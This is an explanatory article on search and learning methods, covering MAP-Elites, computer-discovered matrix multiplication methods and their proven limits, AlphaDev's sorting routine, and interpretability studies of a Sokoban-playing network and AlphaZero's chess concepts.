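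The designer also has to decide what counts as new. A robot's final position is a very good choice in a maze, because reaching the exit means ending at a particular position. When Lehman and Stanley instead counted a robot as new if its distance from the exit was new, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. Under this measure, robots at opposite ends of the maze count as the same if they are equally far from the exit.

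However, the measure did not have to be precise. Recording 200 positions along each robot's route worked about as well as recording only the last one. Dividing the maze into a grid of 16 squares made the search about three times slower, but it still did far better than searching by the distance score.

Novelty search also does not improve a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggest using it to find approximate solutions and then tuning them with an ordinary score. They warn against concluding that novelty search is better than searching for a goal.

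### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality diversity algorithms combine the two approaches by looking for many different solutions that are each good of their kind. The best-known one is MAP-Elites. The designer chooses a few features, such as a robot's final position, and divides their possible values into a grid of cells. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. Fill some cells with random candidates.
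2. Pick a candidate from the grid at random and change it slightly.
3. Score the new candidate and find the cell that matches its features.
4. Keep it if the cell is empty or if it scores better than the candidate already there.
5. Repeat from step 2.

A candidate competes only with others in its own cell, so a robot in a side corridor survives even if another robot is much closer to the exit.

Suppose MAP-Elites runs on the jump function with one cell for each number of ones from 0 to 100. It never compares a string with 97 ones to one with 98, so the gap makes no difference. But progress is slower because it chooses among up to 101 strings at each step. It picks the string with the most ones at least once in 101 steps on average, so each improvement takes at most about 101 times as long as in the count-the-ones calculation. Starting from a string with 50 ones, it needs at most about 123,000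 steps on average.

| Problem with 100 bits | One-parent algorithm | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|
| Count the ones | about 1,250 steps | at most about 123,000 |
| Gap of three | about 2,650,000 steps | at most about 123,000 |

MAP-Elites is more than 20 times as fast with the gap but may be almost 100 times slower without it. It also has an advantage here because the number of ones happens to be a feature that leads straight across the gap.

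*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) proves a similar advantage for set cover. In this problem, each set has a weight, and the goal is to find the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain all *m* items. MAP-Elites finds a collection whose weight is at most ln *m* + 1 times the minimum, or about 5.6 times for 100 items, and its average running time grows polynomially. On at least one version of the problem, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm needs exponential time to come close to this bound. Such guarantees are rare for evolutionary algorithms, but this one does not mean that MAP-Elites finds the optimum.

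Researchers now use MAP-Elites for many different purposes. *DéjàQ* (2026) uses it to evolve problems for training a language model, keeping them varied as well as difficult but solvable. *DEI* (2026) evolves small programs that fight each other in simulated computer memory. One axis of its grid is a program's code length multiplied by its survival time, and the other is how much of the memory the program touches. *Quality Diversity for Reliable Data Driven Time-Use Optimization* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to planning the use of time, keeping good plans that make different trade-offs between goals.

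Choosing the features is still difficult. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) identifies the main design problem as finding a success test, score and features that together produce many different solutions. This normally requires an expert, so the researchers sample many possible scores and features instead. Pure novelty search is still in use. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) runs it on several mazes at once and, like Lehman and Stanley, records only where each robot ends up.

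## How far found algorithms for matrix multiplication and sorting are from the best

Mathematicians have proved limits that no matrix multiplication method can beat, so we can say how far a discovered method could still be from the best one. We know less about the best method than we do about the best eight-bit string when the score is the number of ones, but more than we do about the best gait for a two-legged robot, which nobody knows.

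### Seven multiplications instead of eight

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two matrices A and B, you go through every row of A and every column of B, multiply the matching entries and add up the results. For two-by-two matrices, the top left entry of the product C is

c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁

Each of the four entries in the product of two 2×2 matrices needs two multiplications, so the standard method needs eight. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) lists the seven products. In the example below, A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

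| Step | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | a₁₁ × (b₁₂ − b₂₂) | 1 × −2 = −2 |
| p₂ | (a₁₁ + a₁₂) × b₂₂ | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| p₃ | (a₂₁ + a₂₂) × b₁₁ | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| p₄ | (a₁₂ − a₂₂) × (b₂₁ + b₂₂) | −2 × 15 = −30 |
| p₅ | (a₁₁ + a₂₂) × (b₁₁ + b₂₂) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| p₆ | a₂₂ × (b₂₁ − b₁₁) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| p₇ | (a₂₁ − a₁₁) × (b₁₁ + b₁₂) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| c₁₁ | p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆ | 19 |
| c₁₂ | p₂ + p₁ | 22 |
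| c₂₁ | p₆ + p₃ | 43 |
| c₂₂ | p₅ + p₇ + p₁ − p₃ | 50 |

This saves one multiplication but takes 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, which isn't worthwhile when the entries are single numbers. It helps with large matrices because each entry can itself be a block of numbers, and multiplying two large blocks takes far more work than adding them. The same seven steps then apply to the blocks inside the blocks. For matrices with 1,024 rows, repeating this through ten levels takes 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, multiplications, while the standard method takes 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

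The entries can be blocks only if the method never swaps the order of the factors in a multiplication, since AB and BA are usually different matrices. Rudich and Rousseau (2026), in *Lower Bound of 22 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication over Z*, mention a method for three-by-three matrices that needs only 21 multiplications but relies on such swaps, so it doesn't work on blocks. The records below exclude such methods.

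Mathematicians proved in 1971 that seven multiplications is the minimum for two-by-two matrices. Suppose a method had only six products, each multiplying a combination of A's entries by a combination of B's. We can always choose an A, not all zeros, that makes the left side of three of these products zero, because this sets only three conditions on A's four entries. Three products remain. If A is invertible, meaning that B can be recovered from AB, then the four entries of AB can vary independently as B changes, so three products can't determine them. The full proof also has to deal with methods for which no such A is invertible, which takes longer.

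### A table to take apart

Researchers represent matrix multiplication as a table so that a computer can search for methods. Rudich and Rousseau number the entries of A, B and their product C. Cell (i, j, k) contains 1 if the product of entry i of A and entry j of B is one of the terms added to get entry k of C, and 0 otherwise. For two-by-two matrices, the table has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, eight of which contain 1. For three-by-three matrices, it has 729 cells, 27 of which contain 1.

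Every product in a method fills in a table of its own. Strassen's p₁, for example, goes into c₁₂ and c₂₂, and affects four cells:

| Cell | Value from p₁ | Value needed | Product that corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁₁b₁₂ in c₁₂ | 1 | 1 | none needed |
| a₁₁b₂₂ in c₁₂ | −1 | 0 | p₂ |
| a₁₁b₁₂ in c₂₂ | 1 | 0 | p₇ |
| a₁₁b₂₂ in c₂₂ | −1 | 0 | p₅ |

A method is correct if the tables of all its products add up to the target table. The task is to find the rank, which is the smallest number of such tables that add up to the target. Trying every combination is hopeless because even if the coefficients can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are about 10²⁹⁶ ways to write down 23 products for three-by-three matrices.

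### AlphaTensor's game for one player

In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published AlphaTensor, which uses reinforcement learning. Perminov (2026), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats*, describes its approach as a single-player game. The game works as follows:

1. The board starts as the target table.
2. The player chooses one product, including the entries of C that it goes into.
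3. The computer subtracts that product's table from the board.
4. The game ends when the board contains only zeros, or after too many moves.

Each move subtracts a point, so the method with the fewest multiplications scores best. A neural network suggests moves, and the program searches several moves ahead before choosing one. Training then makes successful choices more likely.

AlphaTensor's best-known result is a method that multiplies four-by-four matrices using 47 products, where two levels of Strassen's method need 49. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaTensor also found a method for five-by-five matrices that uses 96 products, again modulo 2.

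### Flip graphs

Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer soon introduced a simpler search that needs no neural network. Their search starts with a correct method and changes it in ways that keep it correct, whereas AlphaTensor has no correct method until its last move.

The basic change, called a flip, applies to two products that share a factor. Suppose a method adds x × y to c₁ and x × z to c₂. After a flip, it adds x × y to both c₁ and c₂, and x × (z − y) to c₂. The result in c₂ is still xz, because xy + x(z − y) = xz. The number of products stays the same, but the new products may match others that the old ones didn't.

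If two products come to share both factors, the computer needs to calculate only one of them. This is called a reduction. If the search goes a long time without finding a reduction, it can split one product into two, temporarily making the method longer to get out of a local optimum.

*Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Wood, 2025) describes a search with little guidance. Flips don't change the score, so the program makes them at random until it finds a reduction. With the paper's settings, a search on five-by-five matrices would make 12,500 random walks of up to 12.5 million steps each to remove a single product.

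Kauers and Moosbauer used a simpler search than AlphaTensor's. It got from the standard method for five-by-five matrices down to 97 multiplications, one more than AlphaTensor needed. They easily reached 95 by starting from AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication method instead, and published that result in 2023, within about a year of AlphaTensor's. In 2024 another group reached 94 without using AlphaTensor's method. They began with two-by-two matrices and enlarged them one row or column at a time, searching again after each step.

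Starting a search from methods with more products can lead to a better result. For multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×6 matrix, Kauers and Wood got down to 54 products when they started from methods with 60, but only to 56 when they started from methods with 58.

Fast hardware makes up for much of the lack of guidance. In *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F2*, Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026) ran more than a billion steps per second on one graphics processor. Starting from the standard method for four-by-four matrices, their program reached AlphaTensor's 47 products in 40 seconds on average. However, they already knew that 47 was possible and had tuned their settings for each size.

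Medley and colleagues also proved that, modulo 2, flips and splits connect every correct method to every other, so a search can in principle reach the best method from any starting point. But Kauers and Wood point out that the search can easily miss the best method, and that even if the search finds it, nobody can easily tell that no better one exists.

### AlphaEvolve's programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is an evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are computer programs:

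1. A person supplies a working program and a way to score it.
2. A language model reads earlier programs with their scores and proposes changes to the code.
3. The computer runs the new program and scores it.
4. The system keeps promising programs and shows them to the language model in later rounds.

AlphaEvolve uses a language model instead of random mutation to change programs, so the changes are more likely to produce code that runs. For matrix multiplication, it evolved programs that searched numerically for methods, and a program scored well if the method it found used few multiplications.

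AlphaEvolve produced a method for multiplying four-by-four matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method applied twice. Dumas and colleagues note that someone had already announced a similar result. AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, which include *i*, the square root of −1. This is a drawback for matrices of real numbers, because one complex multiplication takes several real ones.

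Dumas and colleagues removed the complex numbers later in the same year. They used the fact that, for any invertible matrices U, V and W,

(U⁻¹AV) × (V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W

You can transform A and B, multiply the transformed matrices and then undo the transformation. This changes the method's coefficients but not the number of products. Suitable choices of U, V and W removed every *i*. Dumas and colleagues also did the reverse with Strassen's method, adding an *i* it doesn't need.

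Their version still uses the fraction ½, so it can't work modulo 2, where dividing by 2 means dividing by 0. AlphaTensor's method, which uses 47 products, works only modulo 2, so neither record replaces the other.

### Records and limits

Markus Bläser proved in 2003 that multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes at least 2*n*² + *n* − 2 products when *n* is 3 or more. *Automated Lower Bounds for Bilinear Complexity over Finite Fields* (2026), by Chengu Wang, gives the general formula, which holds for all the number systems in the table.

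| Size | Products | Year | Method | Numbers used | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 7 | 1969 | Strassen | integers | 7 |
| 3×3 | 23 | 1976 | Laderman | integers | 23 for integers, 19 in general |
| 4×4 | 49 | 1969 | Strassen's method twice | integers | 34 |
| 4×4 | 47 | 2022 | AlphaTensor | modulo 2 | 34 |
| 4×4 | 48 | 2025 | AlphaEvolve | complex numbers | 34 |
| 4×4 | 48 | 2025 | AlphaEvolve's method, transformed | fractions | 34 |
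| 5×5 | 96 | 2022 | AlphaTensor | modulo 2 | 53 |
| 5×5 | 95 | 2023 | flips from AlphaTensor's method | modulo 2 | 53 |
| 5×5 | 94 | 2024 | flips, starting with small matrices | modulo 2 | 53 |
| 5×5 | 93 | 2025 | flips between symmetric methods | modulo 2 | 53 |

Medley and colleagues still list 47 and 93 multiplications as the records modulo 2 in 2026. Kauers and Wood report that most methods found by flips modulo 2 can be converted to work with ordinary fractions, but a few can't.

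The best method for multiplying five-by-five matrices needs at least 53 products and at most 93. Kauers and Wood think the known methods for most of the smallest sizes are probably already the best, which would explain why their searches find improvements only for larger sizes, but they say they don't know for sure.

### Fifty years to settle three-by-three matrices

Julian Laderman published his method with 23 products in 1976. According to Perminov, computer searches have since found more than 17,000 essentially different methods with 23 products, but none with 22. This suggested that 23 might be the minimum but did not prove it.

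In March 2026, Wang raised the lower bound on the number of multiplications needed for 3×3 matrices modulo 2 from 19 to 20. In September, *A Lower Bound of 21 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication over F2* (Wang, 2026) raised it to 21, as did another group independently. Rudich and Rousseau then raised it to 22. In October, *The rank of 3×3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) raised it to 23, the number Laderman's method uses.

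Tomar's proof extends the idea behind the argument for seven products. Suppose a method modulo 2 has 22 products, each with a left factor that is one of 511 possible combinations of A's entries. If A is restricted so that every factor in some chosen group is zero, the products that use those factors vanish. The remaining products must still multiply the restricted A by any B. If that takes at least *R* products, at most 22 − *R* of the original products can have left factors from the group.

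For a group with a single factor, *R* is 21, so no two products can share a left factor. Tomar applied limits like this to millions of groups and listed every set of 22 left factors that satisfied them. There were 75,327,600 such sets, counting those that differ only by a symmetry as one. For each set, a program searched exhaustively for right factors and destinations that would complete the method, and found none.

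No person could check this proof by hand, so Tomar used Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. The stricter of two versions took about 530,000 processor-hours, or 60 years on a single processor. AI tools helped to find the proof and write the programs, but this is less worrying because Lean checked the result. However, the paper is a recent preprint, and Tomar deleted the detailed certificates after checking them, so anyone repeating the whole check has to generate them again.

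The result also covers methods with integer coefficients, because every such method still works when you replace its coefficients with their remainders modulo 2. It doesn't cover methods that use ½, for which the minimum number of products is known only to be between 19 and 23. The 48-product method for four-by-four matrices shows that such fractions can be useful.

### Certain but not explained

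Checking that a record method works is much easier than proving that no method can beat it. To check it, you multiply out the products and compare each cell of the table with its target. A computer can quickly check all 4,096 cells for four-by-four matrices, or all 117,649 for seven-by-seven matrices.

Medley and colleagues found a method for multiplying seven-by-seven matrices with 245 products, three fewer than the previous record. They hadn't recorded the settings, random seeds or timing of the search, so nobody can repeat it exactly. But they published the method with a program that checks it, so others can verify the result without repeating the search. Multiplying out the method proves that it works for every pair of seven-by-seven matrices, whereas testing an antenna in a chamber only shows how it behaves in the directions measured.

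Checking that a method is correct doesn't explain why a method with so few multiplications exists. You can read Strassen's method in a minute and follow every cancellation without learning why seven multiplications are enough. Similarly, a programmer can read the code AlphaEvolve writes and see how it searches without learning why a 48-multiplication method exists.

Mathematicians have partial explanations for these methods, mostly based on symmetry. Dumas and colleagues cite a proof that all seven-product methods for two-by-two matrices are the same method in different coordinates. Other researchers have built Strassen's method from its symmetries and derived Laderman's from a variant of Strassen's. AlphaEvolve's 48-product method also has many symmetries, but Dumas and colleagues write that the structural origins of such symmetries remain unclear.

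One construction based on symmetry multiplies *n*-by-*n* matrices of any size using *n*³ − *n* + 1 products. That gives the optimal seven for two-by-two matrices, but 25 for three-by-three, 61 for four-by-four and 121 for five-by-five. Mathematicians understand this construction, but for these larger sizes they have found methods that need fewer products and have no general explanation.

### Fewer multiplications and faster running

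A method with fewer multiplications can still be slower, because it may need more additions and awkward coefficients. Perminov prefers methods whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1, because they need only additions and subtractions to combine entries. He found 93 such methods for sizes where the known methods used other coefficients.

Dumas and colleagues calculate that the 48-product method takes about 10.8 × *n*^2.79 operations if the computer keeps splitting blocks down to single numbers. The standard method takes about 2*n*³, so the 48-product method needs fewer operations only for matrices with more than about 3,400 rows. A rearranged version takes about 7 × *n*^2.79 operations, which lowers the threshold to roughly 400 rows. Running times also depend on how well a program uses the memory and processor.

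No one has found a way to multiply three-by-three matrices with fewer than 23 products, so researchers have also tried to reduce the additions. *51 Additions per Recursive Step for Rank-23 3×3 Matrix Multiplication* (Sidebottom, 2026) presents a method with 51 additions at each recursive step, one fewer than an earlier method. Another group had published a different method with 51 shortly before. Sidebottom proves that 51 is the minimum for this method and any equivalent to it, but a 23-product method that is not equivalent might need fewer.

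### Sorting three numbers

A claim of optimality can be wrong even for a much smaller problem, such as sorting three numbers. In 2023 DeepMind published AlphaDev, a reinforcement learning system that wrote short sorting routines in assembly language, the basic instructions a processor carries out. Its routine for sorting three numbers had 17 instructions, one fewer than the human-written routine DeepMind compared it with. DeepMind said it had proved that no shorter routine existed by exhaustively searching roughly 10³² programs.

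*Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives two programs for sorting three numbers that are shorter than AlphaDev's. The first has 14 instructions and contains a loop, so the processor may run some of them more than once. In case DeepMind had meant only programs without loops or other jumps, Neri also wrote one of those, with 15 instructions. It compares the three pairs of numbers, combines the results into a single code and looks up that code in a small table that gives each number's place in the sorted order. DeepMind's search probably left out some of the instructions that Neri used, and an exhaustive search can prove a program optimal only among the programs it covers.

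Neri also wrote a routine in the programming language C that sorts three numbers by comparing and swapping them. It puts the last two in order, moves the largest to the end, and then puts the other two in order. Three numbers can be in only 13 orders, counting ties, so anyone can check every case. Unlike Strassen's method, the routine comes with an explanation a beginner can follow.

The table shows the time in microseconds to sort 32,768 triples, after subtracting the time spent reading the test data. Clang and gcc are compilers, which translate C into processor instructions.

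| Processor and compiler | AlphaDev's routine | Neri's C routine | AlphaDev's time ÷ Neri's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen 7, clang | 78.9 | 73.8 | 1.07 |
| Ryzen 7, gcc | 72.1 | 57.5 | 1.25 |
| Intel i7, clang | 36.6 | 30.9 | 1.18 |
| Intel i7, gcc | 26.9 | 20.9 | 1.29 |

Neri's routine was faster in every test, though the tests covered only two processors. He thinks someone had very likely written it before him. Recent compilers turn it into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's routine. Instruction count is only a rough guide to speed, because a processor can run several instructions at once if none of them depends on another's result.

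## What was found inside a Sokoban player and a chess program

A neural network trained by reinforcement learning stores its policy as weights, and nobody can work out a strategy just by reading a million numbers. Researchers can still experiment on the network, as Thompson and Layzell did on the evolved circuit. They have learned the most about a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. It makes plans, although nobody programmed it to, and researchers can now describe much of how it does this. Another group extracted ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and taught some of them to grandmasters, though the researchers couldn't put the ideas fully into words.

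### A puzzle with mistakes you can't undo

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight floor.

Arthur Guez and colleagues designed the network in 2019. The agent loses 0.1 points for every step, gains 1 for each box it puts on a target and gains 10 for finishing the level. An agent that solves a four-box level in 30 steps therefore earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points, provided it never pushes a box off a target. The training was model-free, and nobody told the agent to plan.

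The network has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, which are grids with one number for each square of the board. These numbers, called activations, change as the network runs, while the weights stay fixed after training. The network keeps its activations from one move to the next, which gives it a memory.

Guez and colleagues found that the network solved more levels if it had time to run before its first move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports an increase of 4.7% with six extra steps. This suggests that the network plans, but complicated rules of thumb might also work better with more time. Researchers had to look at the network's activations to tell the difference.

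### Reading a plan with a probe

A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts one fact from the activations. For each possible answer, it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Its prediction is the answer with the highest total.

Suppose a square has only two activations, 2 and −1, and the probe has to predict which way the agent will push a box off that square.

| Answer | Probe's weights | Total |
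|---|---|---|
| right | 3 and 1 | 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5 |
| down | 1 and 4 | 1 × 2 + 4 × (−1) = −2 |

The probe answers "right". Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used similar probes in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, with 32 activations per square and five possible answers, the four directions and "never". They fitted the resulting 160 weights on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000.

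An accurate probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. To check this, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the picture of the board alone, and it did far worse. Adding the activations of the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network stores its plan for a square in that square's own activations.

When the researchers drew the answers as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes often appeared long before the agent used them. A similar probe by Taufeeque and colleagues correctly predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance.

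### Changing the plan

A probe can show that the activations contain certain information, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers change the activations and see how the agent behaves.

In the example, adding the weights for "down" to the activations turns 2 and −1 into 3 and 3. The total for "down" is now 15 and the total for "right" is 12, so the probe's output is "down". If the agent then pushes the box down, the activations helped cause its behaviour.

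Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for a box, and 200 with a short and a long route for the agent. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. In the last layer, this made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push the box the long way in 80.6%. Because any disturbance can change what an agent does, they also tried adding random numbers of similar size, which worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

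These levels were simple and purpose-built. On difficult standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues succeeded in changing the direction of a push in 49.3% of attempts. Some attempts failed because the new push would obviously have left the box stuck, and the agent tended to avoid such pushes. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if at least one of the three other directions worked.

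The probe for the agent's own steps was fairly accurate, but changing the activations it pointed to altered the agent's next step in only 7.1% of attempts. Most of the information it read accompanied the decision without causing it, so a probe's accuracy isn't enough to show what causes a decision.

### How the weights build a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then found that much of the plan could be read without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels by hand, and many each stood for a single direction. A high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from there.

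| What the channel shows | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| path of a box in one direction | 20 |
| path of the agent in one direction | 10 |
| paths in several directions | 29 |
| the agent's next action | 8 |
| positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

The first three rows add up to 59 path channels. When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from the previous move, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. There are more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3%. The long-term plan is therefore mostly, but not entirely, in the path channels.

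The single channels also controlled the agent's actions better than the probes had. Changing the box channels produced a different action in 86.3% of attempts, and changing the agent channels did so in 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe on the same measure. The rate for the agent channels is lower partly because they matter only while the agent isn't pushing a box.

Since a channel has a meaning, the weights between channels have one too. Some weights switch on path channels next to boxes and targets. Others copy activity to a neighbouring square, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. In an idealised corridor with a box on square 1 and a target on square 7, the agent has to push the box right from squares 1 to 6. The "box right" channel would fill up like this:

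| Round | Active squares |
|---|---|
| start | 1 and 6 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 5 and 6 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 |

Working from both ends takes two rounds here, while working only from the box would take five. Other weights pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which adds a turn to the route. These weights are weaker than those that continue the route straight ahead, so it usually turns only where it can't continue straight.

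Walls produce negative activations. The weights that extend a route also spread these negative values back along it, so a dead end fades from its far end and another route can grow instead. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level where the network's first route ran into a wall. When they made the negative values there positive, the dead end stayed, and the final plan went through the wall.

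If two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other, and only the slightly stronger one stays active. When the researchers cut the connections between "down" and "right" in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. They found the same general structure in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so it isn't an accident of one training run.

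Researchers don't fully agree on whether to call this search. Bush and colleagues describe it as a search from both ends that extends many routes at once and evaluates them. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. The mechanism they described a year later lies between these two accounts. Routes compete square by square and can lose before they are complete.

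### Walking in circles

The agent sometimes walks in a small circle at the start of a level and returns to where it was without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the circling gave the network time to finish its plan.

They collected 13,702 such cycles, most of which began within the first five steps. On hard levels, the plan at the start of a cycle scored 51 on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed pushes and false alarms, compared with 68 at the same point in other games. It improved by 0.96 points per step during the cycle, compared with 0.60 outside cycles. Making the agent wait six steps at the beginning removed about three quarters of the early cycles.

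The researchers also trained new networks with a "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty than a step. The smaller the penalty, the more these agents stood still instead of walking in circles. Most cycles are therefore a way to get extra time. The agent solved some levels only when it had this time. Without it, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the other boxes.

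An engineer who saw only the score might have tried to train the agent to stop moving in circles, which could have made it fail the levels it solves only by circling.

### What the account predicts and what it leaves out

This explanation correctly predicts one way the network fails. Activity weakens as a route gets longer, so the network should fail when a box is too far from its target, and it does fail on zigzag levels of 16 by 16 squares or more. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the routes by 1.2, the network solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25. Multiplying them by 1.4 could make the plan get stuck in a loop.

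The network tends to choose short routes because they join up first, and nothing in the path channels measures length, so the account also predicts that it will sometimes choose a longer one. The researchers drew two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one of 13 steps and one of 7, with two squares missing from each. The agent took the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long route, it took the short one.

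Other behaviour is still unexplained, and 21 of the network's channels have no label. The agent sometimes works on one box, moves to another and comes back to the first, which saves walking, but nobody knows how or when the network makes the switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can also change which plan the network selects, for no apparent reason.

This partial account of a network with 1.29 million weights took a great deal of work. Researchers noticed the planning-like behaviour in 2019, and the description of the mechanism appeared in 2025, after several rounds of probes and interventions. The language model that Qiu and colleagues tuned has 7 billion weights, more than 5,000 times as many. Sokoban is also a favourable case, because the channels have the same layout as the board and a plan can appear in them as a drawing. Taufeeque and colleagues warn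 that networks with other designs, or for other games, may work quite differently.

### Chess ideas without names

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) showed that probes can find many human chess concepts in the network, although it was trained without human games. But researchers can only probe for concepts that someone has already thought of.

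Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess ideas that people don't have yet. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, chose different moves. For each position they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with others it had searched but not chosen.

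They then looked for a list of weights, like those of a probe, that gave a higher total at every step of the chosen continuation than at the same step of the rejected ones. Many lists can do this, so they took one as close to all zeros as possible and called it a concept. A concept could also be something AlphaZero avoids, in which case the totals had to be lower.

This produced many candidates, including well-known ideas and patterns that fitted only one position. Two filters removed most of them.

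1. For teachability, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A concept was useful if this worked better than training on random positions. They removed 97.6% of the concepts at this stage.
2. For novelty, they checked whether they could rebuild the concept more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

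Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and about 17 would pass both.

One surviving concept involves provoking a small weakness and exploiting it much later. In one example, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop, which tempts Black to push a pawn, and then retreats the bishop to a good square where most players would have put it immediately. The pawn move leaves Black's king slightly weaker, which makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile for White in one continuation. Grandmasters know how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but this combination was new to the grandmaster who studied the example.

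### Teaching four grandmasters

The students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) thank them by name in an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. Each student worked on three or four concepts in three phases. They first solved puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each phase had about four puzzles per concept. The students received no names or descriptions for the concepts.

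| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But if each concept counts once, the standard error can't be below about 0.3, because the changes are in whole puzzles and vary too much between concepts. The improvement is still probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

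It is also unclear whether the grandmasters learned the particular concepts or just that the answer in this study was usually an odd-looking move. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions could have helped distinguish these explanations, but the study didn't have one. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility, but argue that players at this level look for unusual moves anyway. They call the result a proof of concept.

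An answer counted as "correct" only if it matched AlphaZero's choice. In the last phase, grandmasters often mentioned that move in their notes but played a different one, so the scores may understate what they had noticed.

If the gains are real, people can pick up at least some of AlphaZero's ideas from a handful of examples, but that doesn't yet explain the ideas. Schut and colleagues write that the concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them, and that it may not even be clear what two examples of the same concept have in common. The method can also miss ideas that don't correspond to a simple weighted sum. The first filter removed nearly everything, so the ideas that reached the grandmasters are a small and unusually teachable sample.

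### Policies short enough to read

Instead of explaining a network afterwards, an engineer can insist on a readable policy from the start. One way is to search only among short programs or decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions that end in an action. Another is to train a network first and then copy it into a tree. Schut and colleagues list tree-based models among the common ways to explain trained agents. A typical copying procedure goes like this:

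1. Let the network play, and record each situation and the action it chose.
2. Find the question that best separates the actions, such as "Is the nearest box to the left?", then do the same within each branch until the tree reaches a size limit.
3. Let the tree play. Its mistakes lead to situations the network never met.
4. Run the network on these situations, add its actions to the record and fit a new tree.
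5. Repeat, and keep the tree that scored best in play.

Steps 3 and 4 are included because a copy that is right in 95% of the situations the network reaches can still fail as soon as one error takes it into an unfamiliar one.

The size limit has a drawback that can be measured exactly for a made-up policy on a ten-by-ten grid. The columns *x* and rows *y* run from 0 to 9, and the policy is to go left if *x* + *y* is below 10 and right otherwise. A tree that tests one coordinate at a time has to represent this diagonal border as a staircase.

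| Questions in the tree | Squares with the correct action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75 of 100 |
| 3 | 88 of 100 |
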